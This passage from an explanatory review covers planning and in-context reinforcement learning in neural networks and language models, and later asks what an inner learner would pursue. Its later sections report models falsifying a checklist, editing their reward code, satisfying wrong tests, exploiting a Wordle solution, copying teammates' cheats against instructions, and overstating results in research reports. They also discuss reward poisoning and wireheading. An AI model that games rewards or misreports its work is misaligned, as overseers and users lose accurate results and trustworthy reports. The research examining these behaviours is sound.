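Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory and in a DRC network playing a simplified Pac-Man, so the result extends beyond a single design or game. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Fang and Rajan's transformer is a reason for caution, because it navigated new mazes without appearing to look up the places along its route.

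### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for planning in a larger network, taken from the strong chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible lines of play and spends more effort on the promising ones. The paper removes the search and studies the network alone, a 15-layer transformer that takes in the current position and outputs a probability for each legal move.

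In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured the effect. When they did this in the tenth layer at the square where White's second move lands, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any square not directly involved was, on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

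They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of its attention weights to zero cut the odds the network gave the correct move by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe predicted White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

These results come from 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because the network solved them and a weaker network did not. They show that the network looks ahead in positions likely to need it, but provide little evidence about whether it does so in ordinary play. They also do not show that the network compares one line of play with another. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information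 up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

Leela is an imperfect example of planning without a planner, because its training used one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network learned to predict how often a tree search had visited each move. The training data didn't include the steps of the search, so the network had to learn its own way to predict the result. But its training targets contained the results of planning, whereas DRC was trained only on rewards.

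Sandmann and colleagues also found that a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They studied 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers replaced them with safer, quieter moves. When the researchers shifted the activations to counter this bias towards safer moves, the network solved 72 per cent of the puzzles.

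In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's separate estimate of who would win was also more favourable after the correct move than after the one it chose. So the network had both the right continuation and an evaluation that favoured it, but neither determined its move. A planning mechanism may be only one of several influences on a network's behaviour, and how much it contributes has to be measured. The interventions on DRC's routes provide such a measurement.

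### Foraging in an unfamiliar world

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a survival game in which the agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Sokoban and chess players can see the whole board, but this agent sees only 9 by 11 squares of a 96-by-96 arena. Food runs low where the agent has eaten and grows back slowly, so the agent needs to remember several patches of food. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half.

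The agent was a recurrent network of 512 units, trained with PPO and tested in new arenas with its weights frozen. It therefore had to learn where things were as well as decide where to go, which makes the task closer to in-context reinforcement learning than Sokoban is. Networks without memory did much worse.

In a new arena, the agent first walked in widening loops around its starting point, then travelled directly between patches it had found. It chose patches based on several factors, including how recently it had been there and how much food it had found. The reward encouraged exploration only through the need to survive.

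In a 2026 post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan describe a result they consider a strong sign of planning. Using the network's hidden state, a decoder could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which is roughly the time between the agent's meals (about 95 steps).

However, an agent that always heads for the patch it remembers best would also have a predictable position 50 steps later, even if it never considered another patch or route. According to the post, behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from such a heuristic. Decoding a future position does not distinguish them either. It would help to run an experiment like the one in Sokoban, changing the represented destination to see whether the agent finds a suitable new route.

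Training also required the network to output its position relative to its starting point. This extra objective improved its performance in large arenas, but it means the network did not learn to track its location from reward alone.

### Must a capable agent contain a model?

These agents show that training can produce planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it can follow many different instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one, then take this action". The depth n of an instruction is the number of steps it lists. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

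Suppose that for every instruction of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and the agent is optimal up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.057. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.08.

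The observer extracts this information by offering the agent bets. In the slippery corridor, a step right from cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.8, and the exits are now closed so that the agent can always return to cell 2. The agent is told to step right from cell 2 ten times and achieve one of two results, either at most k successes or more than k. Its first action shows which result it is aiming for. When k is 7, more than 7 successes has a probability of 0.68, so an optimal agent aims for that. When k is 8, at most 8 successes has a probability of 0.62, so the agent aims for that instead. The observer can infer from this switch at 8 out of 10 that the probability of success is about 0.8.

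The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Their experiments suggest that the main result is otherwise fairly robust. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they could recover a good model from agents that did well on average, even though those agents failed completely at some instructions.

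They conclude from this that no method of training can produce a general, far-sighted agent without also giving it a model of the world. Model-free training could still produce such an agent, but only by putting a model into the network, as it partly did with DRC's kernels. The theorem does not apply to DRC itself, because DRC always pursues the same goal and does not take instructions.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem establishes a model in the agent's policy but does not show that the agent uses it, to plan or for anything else. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every state and instruction would satisfy all the conditions. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from it with the same bets, although the table never predicts a consequence or compares two plans. The compression argument, unlike the theorem, gives a reason to expect something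 smaller than such a table.

A later proof makes the gap clearer. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the full state. For the bets in the proof, one optimal policy is to pick the more likely result with the first action and then move at random. The agent will eventually pass through the right state often enough, and nothing it does on the way affects the odds. It has to know which bet is better, but not how to reach any particular state. Cifuentes notes that this policy works because the instructions have no time limit, and that the theorem might fail if slow agents were penalised.

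## Language models that learn from rewards in the prompt

Most of the networks above started from random weights and were trained only on bandits, mazes, puzzles or short sequences of symbols. A large language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing when it is given the same bandit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then learns to imitate good responses to instructions, and finally is trained with reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end, for example if a program passes its tests. Most current methods have no value function and use complete returns instead of TD learning, so the outer algorithm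 does little to encourage a model to represent values.

A language model's training history suggests explanations for its success that did not apply to a small recurrent network. The training text contains RL textbooks and code for UCB and Q-learning, so the model may reproduce an algorithm that people invented. The text also contains many records of people improving by trial and error, such as a forum thread in which a programmer tries four fixes before finding one that works. Learning to predict how such threads continue is a naturally occurring form of algorithm distillation. Or the model may recognise a task whose answer it already learned in training, as nostalgebraist suspected of GPT-3 and arithmetic.

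A language model can also reason in writing before it acts. If it lists the average reward of each arm and compares them, part of the algorithm runs in the text, where anyone can read it. Xie and colleagues proved that a simplified network can use a chain of thought to carry out repeated TD updates.

An experimenter can separate learning from recall by varying the rewards independently of what the model's background knowledge suggests. Suppose one arm of a bandit is named "Highest" but gives the lowest average reward. A model that relies on the name will keep choosing that arm, while a model that learns from the rewards will switch to another. If the names are meaningless strings, the model has only the rewards to guide its choice.

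Even a model that passes this test may have learned its procedure from a textbook in its training data. To rule that out, someone would have to train a language model on text that never mentions reinforcement learning, then give it the same bandits. That text would still contain records of human trial and error, which appear in so much ordinary writing that nobody could remove them all.

### Names against rewards

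Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) ran the test with names in *Semantic Bandits*. Their bandits had three arms, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version the arms were fields, and the model had to choose where to grow crops. The table shows regret, the reward a model lost by not always choosing the best field. A score of 0 means it always chose the best field and 1 means it always chose the worst, so random choice scores 0.5. The rewards in these runs had no noise.

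| Model | "Highest" is the best field | "Highest" is the worst field | Fields have random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random strings as names, Qwen did as well as UCB1, a standard version of UCB, so it could learn from reward alone. With misleading names it did worse than random choice, even though its prompt listed every poor harvest. OLMo did barely better than random choice with meaningless names, so its excellent score with helpful names came almost entirely from the names. Gemini mostly ignored the misleading ranks. But in another version of the task, where it recommended clothes and the names drew on general knowledge, misleading names raised its regret to 0.56.

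The models explored much more when the average rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the differences between the arms were the same as before. Subtracting 100 from every reward would not change UCB1's choices. Austin and colleagues think the models treat a reward as good or bad according to a scale learned from their training text, where 75 looks like a good mark and −25 looks like a bad one.

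In an earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues gave models classification tasks and rewarded correct guesses instead of showing the correct answers. They found that models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters could learn this way with either meaningful or abstract labels, once the researchers had dealt with the instability of the process. According to Austin and colleagues, the models learned more slowly without meaningful labels. Prior knowledge therefore helps these models learn, but some of them can learn without it.

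### Prediction errors inside Llama

These experiments don't show which procedure the models use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for one inside Meta's Llama 3 70B. Their main test was a simplified two-step task with no randomness. Going left led to a state called Apple and going right to one called Orange, with no reward for either. A second choice then ended the episode with a reward. Each run had 30 episodes, and the researchers chose the moves in the first seven at random to make exploration easier. Over 100 runs, Llama did much better than chance and often found the best route. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed close to chance.

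The researchers fitted three simple models to Llama's choices. Q-learning fitted best, followed by a version that valued only immediate rewards, while a rule that repeated past choices did worse than chance. Q-learning's lead was consistent but small. On average, it gave each actual choice a probability only 2 or 3 per cent higher than the immediate-reward version did. None of the three models remembers the route that earned the most reward and repeats it, a strategy that works as well as Q-learning in a world without randomness.

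They then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, which are often easier to interpret than individual units. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, tracked the TD error of the fitted Q-learner with a correlation of 0.58. This feature jumped when the rewards or the layout suddenly changed.

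Setting this feature to zero before each choice reduced Llama's rewards and made its behaviour less like Q-learning. As a control, the researchers removed the feature in the same block that was least correlated with the TD error, which did not make the behaviour less like Q-learning. Forcing the TD feature to a large negative value also made action values and TD errors harder to detect in later activations.

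In a second task, Llama read records of Q-learning agents finding their way across a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the records contained the true rewards than when they contained random ones. Removing four features that tracked the TD error made its predictions much worse, while removing control features made little difference. Llama was predicting Q-learners here, however, so it is less surprising that it represented their TD errors.

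The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named places, and after about 100 steps it predicted the next place almost as well as possible. Its features matched the successor representation, which records how often each place is likely to come up soon after the current one. TD learning can also produce this representation. The TD-like features may therefore be part of a general method for predicting sequences, which a model could learn from predicting text, rather than a procedure for earning reward.

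The interventions show that Llama uses a signal that resembles the TD error, but not that it applies the TD update. An agent that infers a hidden state would also register surprise when rewards change, and would choose badly without that signal. The control was also fairly weak, because it compared the TD feature with one that had little to do with the task's errors. Removing a feature that tracked surprise in general would have been a harder test. An even better test would change the error signal after one particular action and check whether only Llama's estimate for that action changes, and by the amount the TD rule predicts.

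### Too little exploration

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama seven episodes of random moves, but a learner normally has to gather its own evidence. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this. In its main bandit, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.4. In more than 60 per cent of runs with a plain prompt and 500 pulls, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm early on and never returned to it.

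Its behaviour resembled that of a greedy algorithm, which tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. This algorithm never returns to the best arm if that arm fails on its first pull and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first pull. The best arm's average is then 0, and the other arm's average can fall but never reach 0. The first event has probability 0.4 and the second has probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87, so both happen in 35 per cent of runs.

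Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many prompts, but only one combination of model and prompt worked. The prompt gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the list of past pulls with the number of pulls and average reward for each arm. GPT-4 then earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but it failed without the summary. Those counts and averages are a sufficient statistic for the bandit, so an outside program computed the summary that the recurrent networks of 2016 had learned to keep in their activations.

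A year later, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) still found greedy choices. It also found a bias towards actions that appeared frequently in the context, and a gap between what the models knew and what they did. For example, a model might correctly work out which arm to pull and then pull a different one. Using RL to fine-tune the models on reasoning they had written themselves, in bandits and tic-tac-toe, increased exploration and narrowed the gap. Reinforcement learning therefore improved an inner learner that text prediction had left incomplete.

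### Improvement from scores

Results were better on language tasks. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, asked a model for an answer, added the answer and its score to the prompt, and asked again. One task was the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90 per cent of the problems. When it made independent attempts instead and the researchers selected the best one, it solved 49 per cent. It solved 44 and 47 per cent with two methods in which it criticised its earlier attempts in words.

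For the 90 per cent result, the researchers decided when the model should explore, using prompts that alternated between instructions to try something different and instructions to build on its best attempts. When they let the model decide, it still solved 84 per cent. The scores were GPT-4.1's own estimates of how likely each step was to lead to 24, so the model was making better use of its own judgement, without new outside information.

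Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all the scores to zero. This control is hard to interpret because a prompt full of zeros suggests that every attempt failed, which could hurt performance more than giving no scores. In Kwon and colleagues' cleaner test, which used inverted and random scores, the scores made little difference. Both groups included a text-based science environment, so the type of task does not obviously explain the disagreement, though their models and prompts may have differed.

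Song and colleagues' best evidence against recall comes from asking the model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training. They scored each attempt by how much of the real wording it recovered. Independent attempts and verbal criticism soon stopped improving the results, but with scores in the prompt the model kept improving for 200 rounds, so it must have been learning from the scores. It could have done this without a sophisticated algorithm, by keeping phrases from high-scoring attempts and varying the rest.

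They also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B while it wrote stories. In 29 per cent of these heads, the attention to an earlier attempt depended on that attempt's score, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others to failures. These correlations do not show how the model turns a score into a better story.

### Training a language model to explore

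*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2016 recipe to a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In its method, LaMer, the model has three attempts at each task. After each failure it writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next attempt. Training credits each attempt with its own reward, plus 0.6 times the reward from the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward from the one after that.

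A simplified case with two attempts shows why this encourages exploration. Suppose a cautious strategy succeeds with probability 0.3 on each attempt, even after a failure. Another strategy uses the first attempt only to gather information, then succeeds with probability 0.9 on the second. Ordinary training on single attempts favors the cautious strategy, by 0.3 to 0. If the first attempt also gets credit for success on the second, discounted by a factor of 0.6, the cautious strategy is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43 and the exploratory one is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

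Extra attempts helped little after ordinary RL. With one standard method, the model solved 48.8 per cent of Minesweeper boards on the first attempt and 51.6 per cent within three. LaMer beat the RL baselines by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop, using the same number of attempts per training update. Without this training, the model solved 12.9 per cent of Sokoban tasks, 8.6 per cent of Minesweeper tasks and 2.3 per cent of shopping tasks within three attempts. The Minesweeper and shopping results are better evidence of exploration than the Sokoban result, because a Sokoban board has no hidden information and the gain there probably comes from correcting a failed plan.

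A model can also try several approaches within a single long answer. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, argue that models seldom write enough to do this. If an answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending after each token, it reaches 5,000 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. They therefore penalised wrong answers that were shorter than a target length, and penalised repetition to keep the model from padding its answers. Compared with standard RL training, this raised performance by an average of 4.4 per cent on reasoning tasks like those in training and 2.7 per cent on others.

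The model receives no outside reward while writing such an answer, so it has to evaluate whether an approach is working. This makes the process closer to search or planning than to learning from reward. Models rewarded directly for variety learned to raise the measure of variety without reasoning better.

### Practice at a board game

Tests of newer models need a task the models are unlikely to know already. The research group Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, played mostly with cards. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game used for the test. The model normally plays this part ten times, and only its last two games count. Its weights are frozen and its context cannot hold all ten games, so it has to keep notes.

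Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over as many as 30 games. All three scored far below an experienced human, who completed 20 objectives. The models also explored too little. Players build one of 32 broad types of card deck before each game, but the models used their most common type in at least half of their practice games, and sometimes in all of them.

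To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI also compares a model's score after ten games with its score when given only two. Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models' scores by between two and three. Progress has continued, and Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

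GPT-6 Astra's high score alone would have been misleading. Its results rose sharply because it exploited a card that lets a player avoid many of the game's difficulties. The best human player had also found this trick, and Epoch has since banned the card.

These results are good evidence that current models can learn an unfamiliar task with frozen weights, but weaker evidence that they do so by reinforcement learning in the narrower sense. A model's notes can describe the rules, the map and how enemies behave, as well as which strategies scored well, so the model could improve by understanding the game better and planning with that knowledge. Replacing the outcomes in its notes with false ones, as Kwon and colleagues did with scores, would show how much the model depends on reward.

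### Writing the training code

A language model that can run code can also use these algorithms by writing them as programs. Given the rules of the three-cell corridor, it can write value iteration in a few lines, run the program and read off the best moves. If it does not know the rules, it can write a program that trains a new network by trial and error. The RL algorithm then runs outside the language model, so nothing in the model's activations has to resemble it.

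Current models can apply known training methods with little help. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a short prompt, chose the training settings and processors and ran the script for Luna's later stages of training. This did not require Sol to invent a learning algorithm. The language models that wrote new update rules for Sygkounas and colleagues came closer to doing so, but an outside program tested the rules and chose which ones to develop.

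On one benchmark, the best model now designs experiments better than human experts. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best expert's score with less than half the computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. However, the benchmark supplied the problems, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on narrow tasks with easily checked results does not carry over to research in general.

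*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a nearly literal test of rediscovery. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of language-model training. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

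Sol's method, apparently copied from earlier techniques, achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement after adjusting for its slower training. Fable's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. In their reports, both also presented their methods as newer and more useful than they were.

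The study also shows how easily a recalled method can be mistaken for a new one. By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra used a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It got the highest score of any model, though below that of the original paper. It did not mention SDPO in its report, but it had searched the starting code for the name during the work.

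## What an inner reinforcement learner would pursue

The models in Epoch AI's test settled for scores they got by luck, which don't improve a training method. An agent that learns with frozen weights has to treat some quantity as evidence that it is doing well, and that quantity is its inner reward signal. This signal can differ from the reward that the outer algorithm used to adjust the weights, since the network may never have seen that reward.

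### A robot with its score on a screen

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two chutes, one red and one blue. In training, the red chute is correct in half of the episodes and the blue chute in the rest. A parcel earns a point 90% of the time in the correct chute and 10% of the time in the wrong one. After each delivery, a screen shows 1 if the parcel earned a point and 0 if it didn't. Engineers then freeze the robot's weights and install it in a building where every parcel belongs in the blue chute. The screen there is either off or connected to something else.

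If the screen was the network's only evidence in training, the network has to learn from it. A dark screen may look like a 0 to the network, and each 0 multiplies the odds in favour of the other chute by nine. The robot starts with even odds, tries red, sees a 0 and switches to blue. A second 0 makes the odds even again, so the robot keeps sending half the parcels to each chute. If the screen instead gives points for the red chute, the robot soon sends nearly all the parcels there.

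The network may have learned from something else that accompanied the reward, such as a lamp that usually lit up when a parcel went into the correct chute. In that case, the robot will use the blue chute whatever the screen shows, as long as the lamp works, and a working screen will not help if the lamp breaks.

The robot's camera may also have been unable to see the screen or any such lamp during training. The network then has to guess what counts as success, perhaps from the look of the building. It cannot improve its guess during an episode, and changing the screen has no effect. A language model can make a much more elaborate guess by reading its instructions and predicting what a grader would reward.

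When the network does learn from the screen, the different meanings of "inner learner" lead to different predictions. The last column of the table covers the case where a button puts 10 points on the screen. The button was present in training but did nothing then.

| Meaning of "inner learner" | Screen off, read as 0 | Screen gives points for red | Button gives 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour improves because of reward | No improvement | Shifts to red | No clear prediction |
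| Identifies a known task | Alternates between chutes | Acts as in a "red" episode | Ignores the button, which no known task uses |
| Bayes-optimal for the training tasks | Alternates between chutes | Shifts to red | Undefined, because no training task allows this |
| Runs TD learning | Both estimates sink towards zero | Estimate for red rises | Presses more after one accidental press |
| General-purpose learner | Looks for other evidence | Shifts to red | Learns to press |

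Researchers already study false rewards as a security problem, called reward poisoning. Most of this work assumes that an attacker corrupts rewards during training, because an ordinary policy ignores rewards once it is trained. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that an agent that learns in context can also be attacked after its weights are frozen. It proposes training the agent so that its inner algorithm can tolerate some false rewards.

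### Why an inner learner might be worse than fixed habits

A robot with a fixed habit of using the red chute would misplace every parcel in the new building, but it would never find the button. An inner RL algorithm might find it, which is why Demski worried about that more. He added that the inner algorithm might be model-based even when the outer one is model-free, which would bring it a step closer to modelling people and the training process well enough to manipulate them. He saw no reason to expect a learner inside a text predictor to be less goal-directed than one inside an RL agent. But he thought that if inner learners are common, researchers will at least encounter the problem while their systems are still only moderately capable.

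Shah replied that a policy which depends on observations need not have a separate goal. A network playing the video game Pong moves the paddle according to where the ball is, and nobody concludes that it has acquired a new objective. A bandit player's choices depend on past rewards in the same way. The delivery robot could be following a rule of staying after a 1 and switching after a 0, which contains no goal.

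Shah is right that adaptation alone is not evidence of a goal. But that same simple rule would still send parcels down the red chute when the screen is wrong. The robot can cause this kind of harm just by responding to the screen. Whether it has a goal matters more for what it does about the button, or about an engineer who comes to repair the screen.

### Whether reward is the target

Even a robot that presses the button may be trying to deliver parcels rather than pursuing points for their own sake. It may be mistaking the number on the screen for proof of delivery. An experimenter could test this by showing the robot that the screen is faulty. If it is trying to deliver parcels, it should stop pressing.

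The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a similar distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argued that RL training will not generally produce agents that care mainly about reward, because reward in training is a signal that strengthens the computations that led to it, not something the network receives and enjoys.

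In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are the ones for recognising and moving trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but nothing has strengthened a tendency to aim for it. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

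Turner answers the objection that training selects for high-reward agents by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but they require far more exploration than a real agent would do.

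Turner later added that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Gwern objected that the argument fails even for these methods, because they can train a network whose inner algorithm optimizes reward. His example is a two-armed bandit whose reward moves to the other arm once the network's weights are frozen. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards may switch arms after about five pulls without reward, which a network without memory cannot do. Although the outer algorithm has no model of the environment, gwern thinks it has produced an inner algorithm that has one and whose target is reward.

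The switch in this example does not show which kind of algorithm the network contains. Gwern himself remarks that a one-line rule could replace the network and use a tiny fraction of the computation. The rule repeats the last action if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches, so it responds to reward without modelling or preferring anything.

Gwern's case is stronger for systems that plan explicitly. In chess, a tree search that calculates far enough ahead will sacrifice pieces if that makes winning more likely, because its reward depends only on the result. Turner agrees that algorithms which search directly over reward optimize it. He does not extend this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose search relies on a learned estimate of how good each position is. Gwern replies that more search corrects the errors in that estimate. The planner found in the Sokoban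 network, by contrast, builds routes to targets and has no visible score to maximize.

The writer Wei Dai suggested how a reward optimizer might arise when the reward is an input. A curious agent notices the reward, finds that its own behaviour affects it, and thinks of trying to raise it. If the attempt works, training strengthens it. Turner's side replied that a policy-gradient method can only strengthen what the agent has already tried. Turner added that simpler habits may already be earning the reward by then, leaving little for training to strengthen.

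That reply works well for a robot with one fixed task but is much weaker in meta-reinforcement learning, where no fixed behavior does well and a network that ignores its reward input loses reward in every episode. Turner has also dropped one of his original arguments, that an agent early in training would have no concept of reward. Language models already have that concept when their RL training begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He still predicts that RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

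### Steered optimizers

Steven Byrnes described another possibility in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). A steered optimizer also has two layers, but people write the inner learning and planning algorithm. The inner layer learns through one very long episode while the outer layer monitors it and sends it rewards. It tries to predict what brings reward, adopts those things as goals and plans to achieve them. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with older regions steering the neocortex. For example, a person who tries a delicious new food acquires the goal of eating it again, and may cross town to buy it.

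The delivery robot would behave differently under this design. With the screen dark, it could keep pursuing goals it had already formed, such as getting parcels into the blue chute. A wrong number would give it new goals over time. If it understood this, it might avoid looking at the screen, as a person might refuse to try a drug for fear of addiction. Or it might come to value the number itself, which Byrnes compares to hedonism. It would then have a motive to wirehead, which means tampering with the signal to get reward without doing the task.

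Byrnes expected people to write a good learning and planning algorithm sooner than a blind search would find one. The Sokoban network shows that training can find at least a specialised planner. Current language models do not fit his description closely, because their inner procedures come from training rather than from a programmer.

Which of these accounts applies depends on what training produces inside the network. If it produces only fixed habits, Turner's argument from the outer algorithm is enough, and the screen makes no difference after deployment. If it produces an inner algorithm that learns from reward, that argument is not enough, and we need to find out what counts as success for the inner algorithm. One test is to remove the reward input, as Wang and colleagues did with their bandit players. But if an agent forms goals from whatever predicts reward, those goals could remain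 after the signal that created them is gone, so turning the screen off would not reveal where they came from.

### Learning to exploit a score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether OpenAI models of the time, with their weights frozen, would come to exploit a flawed reward. In one task, a user asks the model to check that a list of preparations for an expensive experiment is complete. Some items are unfinished, and it is too late to finish them. The model gets a reward of 1 if it records the list as complete and −1 if it does not. If the reward is low, the researchers show it to the model, ask the model to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same context.

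GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2 per cent of these longer sequences. Other models reached rates as high as 97 per cent. Extra attempts alone can hardly explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. Given no falsifications in 10,000 attempts, the true rate per attempt is very likely below 0.03 per cent, and at that rate reaching 2 per cent would take more than 60 independent attempts.

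The models had no other agent's cheating to copy, so imitation does not explain theirs. But the design does not isolate the effect of reward. The prompt included an instruction to reflect on a poor attempt, and falsifying the list was the only way to do better. A control with the same prompt and random scores would have shown how much the reward contributed.

In the most extreme task, the model could raise its reward by editing the code that computed it. No model did this through repeated attempts alone. This fits a distinction Turner has since drawn between finding an unintended way to score well, which language models often do, and interfering with the reward signal itself, which they rarely do. But the tampering task was also harder, because the model had to change a second file to avoid detection.

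Training can also build these exploits into the weights. When McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts from these sequences, it occasionally edited its reward function in two of three training runs. It never did so after fine-tuning on successful single attempts. The experiments were small, but they suggest how an inner learner could find a behaviour that the outer algorithm then reinforces.

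Two newer experiments examine narrower versions of the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gives models wrong test cases for their programs and lets them change only their own code. Even recent models often moved away from the correct program to satisfy the wrong tests, much as the robot would follow a faulty screen. A model might do this because it trusts the feedback, without caring about the score.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the exploit. After first using it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it. The models had to find the exploit themselves, since no teammate demonstrated it, but repeating it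 may not be learning from reward. A model that remembers where the answer is can look there again whether or not it won. Making the exploit lose some games would show whether the outcome affects how often models repeat it.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Learning from reward and learning by imitation are easiest to compare when an experimenter can vary the example and its outcome separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated.

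In teams, agents could see the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The weights never changed, so this difference came entirely from the context.

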